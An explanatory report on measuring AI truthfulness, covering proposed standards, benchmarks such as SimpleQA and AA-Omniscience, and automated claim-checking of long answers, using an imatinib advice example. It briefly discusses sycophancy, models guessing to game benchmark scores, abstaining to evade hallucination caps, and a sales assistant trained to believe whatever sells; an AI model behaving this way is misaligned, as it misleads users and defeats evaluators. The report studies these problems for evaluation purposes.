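# Tools for measuring and verifying the truthfulness of AI systems

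## What is a truthfulness standard for AI, and what tools would it need?

A truthfulness standard for AI sets the minimum truthfulness an AI system must show in some domain, such as medical information or customer service. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argued for such standards in *Truthful AI* (2021) and explored how governments or industry might run them. They expected AI systems to hold personalised conversations with millions of people and thought existing law would suit these systems badly. Laws against fraud or perjury often require an intention to deceive, which is hard to ascribe to a machine.

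Enforcing a standard requires detecting violations, which can take a lot of work even for a short exchange. Suppose a patient who has just started taking tablets of the cancer drug imatinib asks an AI assistant what to eat and drink with them. The assistant tells the patient to take the tablet with a meal and a large glass of water, says that grapefruit juice is fine, and advises against the herbal remedy St John's wort. All of this is correct except the claim about grapefruit juice, which can raise the level of imatinib in the blood.

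### How a language model comes to state falsehoods

The assistant runs on a language model, a program that writes an answer by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes for working scientists how developers build such a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict words from a huge collection of existing text, which includes errors and outdated information. Fine-tuning, usually on human ratings of answers, then pushes it towards helpful behaviour. After both stages, the model still produces plausible continuations rather than drawing on a store of verified facts, and "grapefruit juice is fine" reads as smoothly as the opposite. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false or unsupported claim that a model presents as fact.

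Some of these falsehoods come from the training text. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2021, would answer that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, because people write that it does. Evans and colleagues argued that a larger model trained the same way would only get better at imitating such mistakes.

Language models would produce other falsehoods even if every sentence in their training data were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by relating the writing of text to an easier task, telling valid texts from false ones. Any language model can do the easier task if we count a text as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate on this sorting task, apart from two correction terms that are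 small when false alternatives far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities roughly match those of its training data. A model can learn to sort good spelling from bad because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays have no pattern to learn. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate after pre-training is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, so if a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong because these appear often in the training data.

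Fine-tuning and web search reduce these errors, but fine-tuning can also add new ones by encouraging sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Evans and colleagues worried more about systems that developers train to win clicks or sales, because this training makes any falsehood that earns a reward more likely, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

A model can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that it does not know. Developers often compare models by their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues found that most popular benchmarks give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing instead of abstaining can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

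### Why truthfulness and not honesty

Evans and colleagues define a system as truthful if everything it states is true, and as honest if it believes everything it states. A system with false beliefs can therefore be honest without being truthful. In practice, they also call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods, since no system that makes many statements could avoid them all. A system that never states anything meets both definitions, so developers also have to aim for usefulness.

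An honesty standard does not punish innocent mistakes, so it may seem fairer, but checking it requires knowing what the system believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that researchers can sometimes work out from a model's internals what it assesses to be true. Where they cannot, it calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined". By contrast, an evaluator needs only pharmacology to check whether the claim about grapefruit juice is true.

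An honesty rule, which forbids a system from saying what it does not believe, also has a loophole. A system rewarded for making a false statement can earn the reward and still follow the rule by coming to believe the statement. Training might cause this by accident, or a developer might do it on purpose, with a sales assistant that sincerely holds whatever belief sells the product. The rule also runs into difficulty when many components jointly produce an answer and none of them asserted anything it disbelieved. Evans and colleagues compare this to a company whose spokeswoman repeats in good faith what her colleagues know to be false.

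A truthfulness standard requires somebody to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues concede that every mechanism for doing so will make errors, and that political interests could capture it and use it for censorship. Their main safeguard is to let a system express almost any view with suitable caveats. It could even say that the Earth seems flat, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. A later review, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), points out that philosophers also dispute what truth is, and that rival theories could support different standards. The choice of theory hardly matters for a question about grapefruit juice, but it might for one about how minimum wages affect employment.

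The definition is also deliberately narrow. An assistant that warned a patient about St John's wort but not grapefruit would have stated nothing false, even if the patient found the answer misleading. The proposed remedy, called truthfulness amplification, is to ask more questions. The patient could ask, "Would a pharmacist say you had left out anything important?" A truthful system would have to admit the omission or decline to answer, and a refusal ought to make the patient suspicious. This works only if the system can answer such questions and people habitually ask them.

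### The negligent falsehood

Evans and colleagues propose a standard that rules out negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognised as such. A ban on all false statements would be unworkable because neither evaluators nor the system always know what is false. The warning about grapefruit juice has long been public, so the assistant's statement is negligent. If researchers had discovered the interaction a month after the conversation, the same statement would still have been false, but not negligent.

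The test is what AI systems in general could manage with the information available, because judging each system by its own abilities would reward companies for deploying weak ones. Neither motive nor harm is part of the test. Finding out whether this patient drank the juice and was harmed by it would take a separate, much more expensive investigation.

No single probability counts as "unacceptably likely" to be false. A statement that is probably true can still fail the standard if the system made it with far more confidence than was warranted. People may want a stricter threshold for legal information than for television recommendations, and Evans and colleagues would make penalties rise steeply with the severity of the falsehood.

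They also expect the standard to change over time. As AI improves, systems get better at misleading people without breaking any fixed rule, and better at complying with stricter rules. A lenient standard at the start keeps useful products affordable, and if evaluators judge negligence by comparison with current systems, the standard tightens as those systems improve. The exception is any domain where falsehoods do so much harm that a minimum standard should apply regardless of what AI can achieve, even if that keeps AI out for a while. Advice on cancer drugs could well be one such domain. Because a system that passes now may not meet a later standard, evaluators also need tools cheap enough to use repeatedly.

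### Before release and after it

Certification means evaluating a system before release to decide whether it meets a standard. Adjudication means deciding after release whether a statement or a system violated the standard. For an AI assistant that answers patients' questions about medicines, a certifier would test it on a large set of such questions before any patient used it. An adjudicator might start from one patient's complaint, and would need a record of the conversation.

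Certifiers can examine a system thoroughly, but their questions may not resemble what patients ask. Adjudicators work with real conversations, but mostly those that somebody challenged, and a patient who believed the advice about grapefruit juice has no reason to complain. Evans and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, and perhaps also searching a system's first few hundred real conversations for falsehoods, with the users' consent.

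Judging a system also differs from judging a statement. One clear falsehood can settle a complaint, but it is little evidence of how often the assistant is wrong. Average-case evaluation measures that frequency over a range of inputs, per claim, per question or per conversation. The unit matters because a developer could improve a per-claim score by padding answers with obvious truths. The range of inputs matters too. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, which used data from real elderly patients, found quality scores from −19.0% to 95.2% depending on the chatbot. The answers also varied with the language of the question, and they got worse as patients' kidney function fell and their list of medicines grew, a decline that a test built around uncomplicated patients would have missed.

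Worst-case evaluation looks for the most serious falsehoods a system can be made to state, typically by searching for inputs that cause them. Evans and colleagues doubt that any system could avoid negligent falsehoods on every possible input, so they propose the weaker requirement that a system never lie to cover up an earlier mistake. If the patient asks whether grapefruit affects how the body breaks down imatinib, the assistant should say that it does and withdraw its earlier advice.

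### The jobs that tools must do

Sametinger, Maas and colleagues (2026) did several of the necessary jobs by hand in *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*. They asked Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini four patient questions about each of 20 cancer drugs, asking each question three times.

The first step was claim extraction, which split each answer into statements that could be checked one by one. The imatinib answer, for example, splits into advice on meals, juice and herbal remedies. Copilot's 240 answers yielded 1,525 statements, and Gemini's 231 answers yielded 1,694. Gemini refused to answer the other nine times.

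Each statement then needed a ground truth, the verdict or answer that an evaluation treats as correct. The researchers used fact sheets from a clinical centre that advises patients on these drugs. They also needed a grader, the person or model that decides whether an answer is correct. A medical student graded the statements, and a clinical pharmacist and a physician reviewed the grades. But they could grade only statements that had a counterpart on the fact sheets. Of the 1,842 passages that Gemini's own checking feature had marked as matching web content, only 985 had a counterpart. Graders' expertise is another limit. In 2021 Evans and colleagues could assume that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost any question, but that assumption has since become much less certain.

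Scoring a system requires a formula for combining the verdicts on its statements. Sametinger and colleagues counted true statements about drugs as 100%, partly true ones as 50% and false ones as 0%, which gave mean accuracies of 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini. A plain average like this can hide a dangerous falsehood among minor imprecisions. Evans and colleagues suggest scoring how bad each claim is as (1 − accuracy)^a, where accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and a higher *a* gives more weight to the worst claims. Four claims of accuracy 0.75 together count as much as one outright falsehood when *a* = 1, but only a quarter as much when *a* = 2.

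If the assistant had said it was 90% sure about the grapefruit juice, evaluators would also have to measure its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often its statements prove true. Evans and colleagues show that calibration is not enough by itself. A system that assigns 90% confidence to nine clear truths and one clear falsehood is perfectly calibrated, yet it can choose the falsehood to suit its purpose. Tests of honesty would help by showing whether the assistant had made a mistake about grapefruit or had contradicted what it held to be true.

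Evaluators must also show that they have tested enough answers. If the assistant states a negligent falsehood once in every 1,000 answers, a test of 240 independent answers will contain none about four times in five.

Test results may also describe a different system from the one people are using. Sametinger and colleagues collected their answers in June 2024 and published them in June 2026, by which time Google had replaced Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model they tested. A certifier faces the same problem, and a developer could also submit one system and deploy another. Attestation, technical evidence that a remote machine is running a particular piece of software, could rule that out, but Evans and colleagues knew of no general method that did not require trusting some part of the machine.

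The last job is settling disputes. The assistant's developer might reply that "fine" meant an occasional glass, or that the assistant had relied on a reputable website that was wrong. Someone with authority has to hear the argument, decide what the sentence meant and give a verdict.

Evans and colleagues sketched these tools before most of them existed, and they expected practical experience to overturn some of the sketches. Parts of the list were still at the design stage four years later. *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposed a benchmark that would extract every claim a careful reader could attribute to a model and check each one against sources. Forethought considered a related tool, automatic scoring of public figures' past statements, more or less feasible already, at a cost of cents to hundreds of dollars per person. It expected that getting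 people to use and trust the scores would be harder.

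## How is accuracy on short factual questions measured?

The simplest way to measure truthfulness is to ask a system many questions that each have one short correct answer, such as a name, date or number. A grader compares each reply with a stored reference answer, and the evaluator counts the matches. Evaluators don't have to split replies into claims or research the answers again for each system. "Does grapefruit juice raise or lower the level of imatinib in the blood?" would suit such a test, but "What should I eat with my tablets?" would not, because it has many good answers.

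### TruthfulQA and SimpleQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They tested their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them.

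TruthfulQA counted an answer as truthful if it avoided asserting anything false, so "No comment" counted too. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, while a person with internet access was truthful on 94%. The model's answers were both true and informative 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the person's. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family, as one would expect if they were better at imitating human mistakes.

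TruthfulQA targeted one known weakness, so GPT-3's score of 58% does not estimate how often the model told the truth in ordinary use. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists TruthfulQA among the benchmarks that are now saturated, meaning that modern models score too high for the results to distinguish the best ones.

OpenAI's SimpleQA was a harder test of factual recall. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how paid trainers wrote its 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time, so trainers asked "which city" instead of "where". A second trainer answered every question independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed. At least one of four answers to each question from OpenAI's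 models also had to be wrong.

SimpleQA grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's o1-preview did best in 2024 with 42.7% correct, ahead of GPT-4o with 38.2%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right, but it left 35% of the questions unanswered, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. So GPT-4o answered 61% of the questions wrongly, and Claude 36%.

This difference barely shows in the benchmark's main score, an F-score. It is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. GPT-4o scored 38.4 and Claude 35.0. If a model attempts *m* of *n* questions and gets *c* right, its F-score is 2*c*/(*n* + *m*). One more guess raises the score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current score, so GPT-4o would have gained from any guess with more than about a 19% chance of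 success.

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the F-score can reward guessing and suggested an alternative that avoids this. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *p* points, where the evaluator chooses *p* to suit the use. With *p* = 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempts are correct, a threshold that no model they tested reached.

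### Repairing the answer key

SimpleQA quickly became an industry standard, so its faults began to matter. Wei and colleagues had estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty, after a third trainer answered a sample of 1,000 questions. Haas and colleagues, at Google, found other problems, such as 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Their replacement, SimpleQA Verified, keeps 1,000 questions.

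They first removed near-duplicate questions, questions whose source websites restrict AI developers from using their content, and surplus questions on common topics. When they had a choice, they kept questions that three leading models had all got wrong. This left 1,218 questions. They then discarded 145 of these (12%), mostly because the question was ambiguous or its sources disagreed. This share is much higher than 3%, probably because choosing questions that good models miss also selects questions with wrong reference answers.

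The grading of numerical answers was also too strict. Under the old rules, 8,333 was a wrong answer for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, because the reference answer was 8,282. The new version accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Together, the earlier discards and the wider ranges raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0 to 58.4. Haas and colleagues then dropped 73 questions that all the leading models had answered correctly, and the score fell to 55.6, still the highest of the 13 models tested.

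So a score of 55.6 depends heavily on which questions the curators kept. It can be used to rank models, but it is a poor guide to how often a user will encounter a false statement. The short-question set in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) is somewhat closer to everyday use, because it was drawn from questions that reflect the interests of many users and Wikipedia had to support every answer. But it too includes only questions that models found hard.

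Developers do not have to publish these scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that few makers of leading models reported SimpleQA results, although almost all reported tests of general capability. Comparisons therefore depend a good deal on outside testers.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and publishes rankings, designed its AA-Omniscience benchmark to measure both what a model knows and whether it abstains when it does not know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

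An AI agent (a program that carries out a series of steps by itself) running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then filtered and revised them. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It deleted a question about when the documentation for the Python programming language was last modified, because it tested knowledge of a particular source rather than of the subject. People reviewed the results, and Jackson and colleagues also ran the questions on models from many companies to make sure they were difficult enough.

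This process is much cheaper than paying trainers, and it lets the company add topics or replace old questions quickly. But questions written by GPT-5 may be phrased in ways that suit GPT-5 and related models. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest using several companies' models to write future versions.

During the test, a model has no search engine or other tools. Its instructions are to give just the answer, and to be clear if it does not know or needs more context, because that is better than a wrong answer. A second model then assigns one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton:

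- "24.8" is correct.
- "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but not detailed enough.
- "28.0" is incorrect.
- "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three main measures are:

- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

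The net score, which Artificial Analysis originally called the Omniscience Index, is the penalty score suggested for SimpleQA with *p* = 1, multiplied by 100. It runs from −100 to 100, and a score of zero means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones.

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer, so it is not the percentage of all the model's answers that are false.

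### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and only two of the other 35 models scored above zero. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered more questions correctly, 39% against 36% for Claude. But GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions, compared with 31% for Claude. By the time of Stanford HAI's report, hallucination rates across 26 models ranged from 22% to 94%.

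Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, this version has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics. The company removed saturated questions and the 600 it had made public, which developers could have used in training. It also corrected faulty questions and added new ones. The grading model had already changed in August. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this change moved most models by less than a point on its overall index of AI capability.

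On the leaderboard for the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The 67 is not directly comparable with the earlier 4.8 because the questions have changed. But most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original, so the improvement since 2025 is real and the difference between the two scores probably understates it.

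Any standard that set a pass mark on this benchmark would have to specify the version, because otherwise a system could pass in September and fail in October without having changed. To move to a new version, a regulator could run some older systems on both versions and adjust the pass mark to match.

Dropping saturated questions also causes a problem for a standard based on negligent falsehoods. If every leading model knows an answer, a system that gets it wrong has said something that other AI systems of its time could easily have recognised as false. A certifier would therefore want to keep many of these questions to detect negligence, even though they don't help rank the best models, and might expect scores close to 100% on them.

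### Choosing a measure for a standard

The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so subtracting it from accuracy gives the percentage of wrong answers. For Claude Fable 5.2, this is about 79 − 67 = 12%. The model did not answer 21% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, is about 12/21, or 57%. Allowing for rounding in the published figures, the true rate is between roughly 51% and 63%.

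Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, share the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, about 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. A standard that required a net score of at least 65 would pass Claude Fable 5.2 and fail both Gemini models, while one that capped the hallucination rate at 10% would do the opposite.

The table compares Claude Fable 5.2 with four invented systems, each answering 100 questions.

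| System | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (approximate) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 79% | 67 | 57% |
| Knowledgeable and cautious | 60 | 2 | 38 | 60% | 58 | 5% |
| Ignorant and usually silent | 5 | 4 | 91 | 5% | 1 | 4% |
| Always answers, right half the time | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

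The ignorant system has a better hallucination rate than the knowledgeable one, although nearly half of its answers are false. The net score has a different flaw, because it gives zero both to a system that says nothing false by abstaining from every question and to one that is wrong half the time. In November 2025, a model that abstained from every question would have ranked fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues note that no real model came close to this, since every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. But a developer that only had to stay under a cap on hallucinations would have a reason to make its model abstain from nearly every question.

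Learning more can also raise a model's hallucination rate. If Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to five of the nine questions it had left unanswered or only partly answered, its rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/16 (75%), even though it made no new false statements. Stanford HAI interprets a lower rate as a sign that a model either knows more or is better at recognising when it is unsure. The inference that it knows more is unreliable, because new knowledge lowers the rate only where it replaces wrong answers.

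The size of the penalty also matters. Jackson and colleagues consider reducing it to half a point per wrong answer, so that a model that answers half the questions correctly and half wrongly would score higher than one that answers none. For medical advice, a larger penalty would presumably be better. With the nine-point penalty suggested for SimpleQA, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, while the cautious system in the table would score 60 − 9 × 2 = 42.

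The most relevant figure for a truthfulness standard is probably the share of all questions that a system answers wrongly. It is not one of the three main measures, but it can be calculated from two of them. A standard that capped this share would also need to set a minimum accuracy, so that a system could not pass by declining to answer every question. Artificial Analysis's overall index counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately, with twice the weight on accuracy, and does not use the net score.

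An overall score can also hide weakness in the domain a standard covers. In 2025 Claude 4.1 Opus led overall and in law, but xAI's Grok 4 led in health. Anyone setting a standard for medical information would need the health results from the full question set. Jackson and colleagues warn that the 600 public questions were too few for reliable results in a single domain.

### What short questions leave out

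These benchmarks test what a model can recall unaided, but many of the assistants people use can search the web. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools scored almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, so a certifier should test a product with the same tools that its users will have. The result does not show that search makes a system truthful in general, because the question writers had to find web pages that stated each answer. Jackson and colleagues argue that recall still matters because a model needs some knowledge to search well, for example to recognise what an acronym refers to.

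AA-Omniscience's instructions also differ from ordinary use, because they tell the model that no answer is better than a wrong one. A patient who asks about imatinib does not add this reminder, and a model may guess more readily without it. Lin and colleagues found that the choice of prompt significantly affected how truthful GPT-3 was. AA-Omniscience therefore measures how well a model can hold back when told to, but a certifier would also want to know whether it holds back without the instruction. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

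A larger gap is that Wei and colleagues left open whether models that are good at short factual answers also write accurate long ones. A single short question also shows little about how deeply a model knows its subject. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests this depth by asking for an overview of about 200 words that must include three particular facts, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. It draws the subjects at random from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, so the questions do not become outdated as a fixed list does. However, grading is much more complicated, because software must first decide whether the answer is about the right subject and then look for each fact.

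Short-answer tests exclude contested questions almost by definition. SimpleQA's trainers had to write questions with an indisputable answer, and Haas and colleagues removed questions whose sources could not be reconciled. This makes the grading dependable, but a high score doesn't show how a system handles contested questions, such as how minimum wages affect employment or a medical question on which good studies disagree.

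## How are long answers checked for false claims?

A question like "What should I eat and drink with my tablets?" has many good answers, so a grader cannot match the reply to a stored answer. Evaluators instead split the reply into claims and look for evidence on each, as Sametinger and colleagues did by hand for replies about cancer drugs. Software can now do every step, usually with a language model at most of them, but a mistake at any step can change the score.

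### One answer, step by step

Suppose the assistant gives the patient on imatinib this answer:

> Starting a new drug can feel daunting. Take imatinib with a meal and a large glass of water. Grapefruit juice is fine. Some people think herbal remedies are always safe, but avoid St John's wort. It lowers the level of the drug in your blood.

The software first selects the sentences that contain something to check, so it leaves out the remark about feeling daunted. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that discards imperative sentences along with opinions. Here that would remove "Take imatinib with a meal", which is advice a patient would act on. A checker for medical information would have to keep such sentences and reword them as claims about what patients should do.

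A language model then splits the remaining sentences into separate claims, so "with a meal and a large glass of water" becomes two claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) gives criteria for a good split. Each claim should be checkable, follow from the original sentence and make sense without it. Together the claims should cover every checkable fact in the sentence, and they should be about as detailed as the claims that the checking model handles best.

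Splitting often strips away context that a claim needs, so the next step is to put it back:

| Claim after splitting | Claim with its context restored | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Take imatinib with a meal | Patients should take imatinib with a meal | Supported |
| Take imatinib with a large glass of water | Patients should take imatinib with a large glass of water | Supported |
| Grapefruit juice is fine | Grapefruit juice is safe for patients taking imatinib | Refuted |
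| Herbal remedies are always safe | Some people think herbal remedies are always safe | Supported |
| Avoid St John's wort | Patients taking imatinib should avoid St John's wort | Supported |
| It lowers the level of the drug in your blood | St John's wort lowers the level of imatinib in the blood | Supported |

Without this step, three of the six claims could not be checked reliably. "Grapefruit juice is fine" is true for most people, so a checker that saw only those words might well pass the one dangerous error in the answer. "Herbal remedies are always safe" is false, but the assistant only reported that some people think so. Nobody can check "It lowers the level of the drug in your blood" without knowing what "it" and "the drug" are.

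When a sentence is split into separate claims, software can fail to notice that one of them has lost a name. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) split a sentence about Albert Einstein's 1905 theory and 1921 Nobel Prize, and the second claim read "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921." The paper's test for lost names found nothing wrong because Einstein's name was still in the first claim. Only a check of each claim by itself caught the "He", which the software then replaced with Einstein's name.

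Once the claims can stand alone, the software searches for evidence on each one, on the web or in a chosen set of documents. A model reads the evidence and decides whether it supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The software then combines the verdicts. The evidence supports five of the six claims here, so the answer scores 83%. An evaluator who required every claim to be right would fail the answer.

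### Precision and coverage

Min and colleagues made this approach popular in 2023 with FActScore, which they applied to biographies written by language models. It splits a biography into short factual claims and compares them with Wikipedia. If an answer contains *N* claims and the source supports *S* of them, its factual precision is *S*/*N*. A model's score is the average precision of its answers.

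SAFE, which was released in 2024 with a set of questions called LongFact, checks claims using Google Search instead of Wikipedia. According to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a model writes five search queries for each claim, reading the results of each before writing the next, and then decides whether the results support the claim. The model sees only the short extracts on the results page, so it can miss evidence in a table or footnote and mark a true claim as unsupported. An ambiguous extract can also lead it to accept a false claim.

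VeriScore (Song et al., 2024) extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. For each sentence, the extracting model also receives the three sentences before it and the one after it, which would be enough to identify both "it" and "the drug" in the imatinib answer.

Factual precision has an obvious weakness. An assistant that replied only "Imatinib is a cancer drug" would score 100%, beating the 83% of an answer that actually helps. SAFE's designers therefore introduced a measure that also rewards coverage. It needs a target, *K*, for the number of supported claims a full answer should contain:

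- Precision = *S* / *N*
- Recall at *K* = *S* / *K*, up to a maximum of 1
- F1@*K* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With *K* = 6, the imatinib answer has a precision and a recall of 5/6 each, so it scores 83%. The one-claim reply has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 1/6, so it scores 29%. The ranking depends on the choice of *K*, because with *K* = 1 the short reply would again score higher.

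Padding can still raise an answer's F1@*K*, because the metric counts supported claims whether or not the patient needed them. If the assistant added ten obvious truths about imatinib to its original answer, 15 of 16 claims would have support and its F1@6 would rise to 97%, even with the grapefruit error still in place.

### CitizenQuery-UK

One way to discourage irrelevant truths is to compare each answer with a reference answer to the same question. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about British public services, such as benefits, taxes and immigration. Its dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 pairs of questions and reference answers, which a language model wrote from 2,781 pages of the government website gov.uk. The model wrote each question in the style of a public forum post, as if the person asking had a particular age, education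 and income.

Majithia and colleagues preferred this to a web search because the government is the authority on its own rules, while other sites may be wrong or out of date. They also chose not to check answers directly against the government's pages. One page may give different rules for people under 18 and for people who are not British citizens, so the judge would have to work out which ones apply to the person asking.

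In the F1@*K* scoring, a claim counts as supported only if the reference answer backs it up, and *K* is the number of facts in the reference. Eleven models were tested, seven of them on 7,355 questions and four OpenAI models on a sample of 500. When the models were given no example answers to imitate, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average F1@*K*, 0.87, and Kimi-K2 the lowest, 0.75. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but an average of only 0.81, so it must have done very badly on some questions. That matters for a public service because a person who gets a bad answer can't tell that it is bad. No model declined to answer more than 1.4% of the questions.

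Every model also made more claims than the reference answers, from about five extra per answer for Gemini 3 Flash to 17 for Claude. This is hard to reconcile with the high scores. Half of Claude's answers scored at least 0.92, which requires a precision of at least 0.86. If each fact in the reference could support only one claim, an answer with 17 extra claims would need a reference with about 100 facts to reach that precision. The average reference answer is about 500 characters long, which is too short to hold that many.

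The judge, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B, must therefore have accepted many claims that repeated one another or went beyond the reference. Majithia and colleagues chose F1@*K* partly to penalise repetition, but repeating a fact can raise the score because the formula counts supported claims, not distinct facts. However, they found little overlap in a sample of the split claims. The judge more likely accepted claims that went beyond the reference, in which case the scores overstate how closely the answers follow government guidance.

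Reference answers also go out of date whenever a policy changes. Majithia and colleagues are building software to update theirs periodically. A certifier would need something similar, or it would penalise systems for answers that are correct under the current rules.

### When splitting helps and when it harms

Splitting a sentence into more claims makes each claim simpler, but it also gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a checker correctly accepts 95% of true claims, its errors are independent, and a sentence passes only if all its claims do. A completely true sentence would pass 86% of the time if split into three claims and 57% of the time if split into 11.

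Real systems produce similar numbers. Magomere and colleagues ran FActScore's and VeriScore's instructions for splitting text into claims on the same small model. On single sentences written by the AI search engine Perplexity, FActScore's instructions produced about 11 claims per sentence and VeriScore's about 2.5. Across six test settings, which included much longer texts, the averages were 23 claims for FActScore and 8 for VeriScore.

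VeriScore's instructions also led to better verdicts, with a macro-F1 of 69.8 against 65.5. (Macro-F1 averages two F-scores, one for identifying supported text and one for unsupported text.) Magomere and colleagues then trained their own splitter, partly by rewarding it when its claims led the checker to the right verdict. It also produced about 8 claims on average and scored 71.8. DyDecomp, which averaged fewer than two claims, scored 65.9, about the same as splitting a lot, but it used different models, so the comparison is less direct.

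The evidence used to check claims matters, as well as the number of claims. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) studied 399 complex claims posted on Twitter during five breaking news events. They split these into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the sentences in news articles that supported or contradicted each one. A language model then judged whether the original claims were true.

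Splitting significantly improved the model's verdicts when each small claim came with its own marked sentences. When the model got all the articles again after every small claim, splitting did not help and often made the verdicts worse. Akhter and colleagues found the same problem in two other collections of claims, one covering many subjects and one about Covid-19. This could explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether splitting helps.

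They also found that a confident wrong verdict on a small claim did more damage to the final judgment than a cautious "unverified". They studied rumours, not AI answers, and people had picked out the evidence, which an automatic system would have to do itself. Still, the results suggest that developers of these tools may gain more from finding the right passage for each claim than from splitting claims further.

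Wang and colleagues designed ElementCheck to split sentences only when necessary. It identifies the entities in a sentence and links each pair that the sentence connects with a checkable fact. In "St John's wort lowers the level of imatinib in the blood", for example, it could link the herbal remedy to the drug. If all the entities form one connected network and no two are more than three links apart, the system checks the sentence without splitting it.

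For a more complicated sentence, the system checks each link alongside the full sentence, so that it doesn't lose qualifiers such as "some people think". If the evidence refutes any link, the system treats the whole sentence as refuted. If the evidence leaves some links undecided, the system writes a new claim about only those links and searches again.

To test ElementCheck, Wang and colleagues took claims that people had already checked and matched them to the sentences they came from, which gave 5,020 sentences from 380 AI answers. They also used two specialist benchmarks. Across five underlying language models, ElementCheck had the best average score of the methods they compared, at a reasonable cost. Judging whole sentences has a drawback for a truthfulness standard, because one minor slip gets the same verdict as several serious errors, and an adjudicator would still want to know which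 part was false.

### Supported claims and true claims

All these methods test whether some piece of evidence supports a claim. Evidence can support a false claim or fail to support a true one.

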